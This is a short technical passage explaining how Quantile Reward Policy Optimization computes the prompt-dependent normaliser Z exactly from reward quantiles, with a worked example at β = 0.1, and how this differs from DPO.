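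Comparing answers is also not the only way to remove a component that depends on the prompt. In the derivation of DPO, that component is β · log Z(x), which cancels because both answers share it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates Z exactly instead. It replaces an answer's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the same for every prompt:

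```
Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β · [exp(1/β) − 1]
```

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β · log Z is about 0.77. The ideal value of β times an answer's log-ratio is therefore q − 0.77, so an answer should become more probable if it beats more than 77% of the reference model's answers. Each answer has its own target with no unknown term that depends on the prompt, so the model can learn it by pointwise regression. But the method needs numerical rewards for a sample of the reference model's answers, which ordinary preference pairs do not provide.
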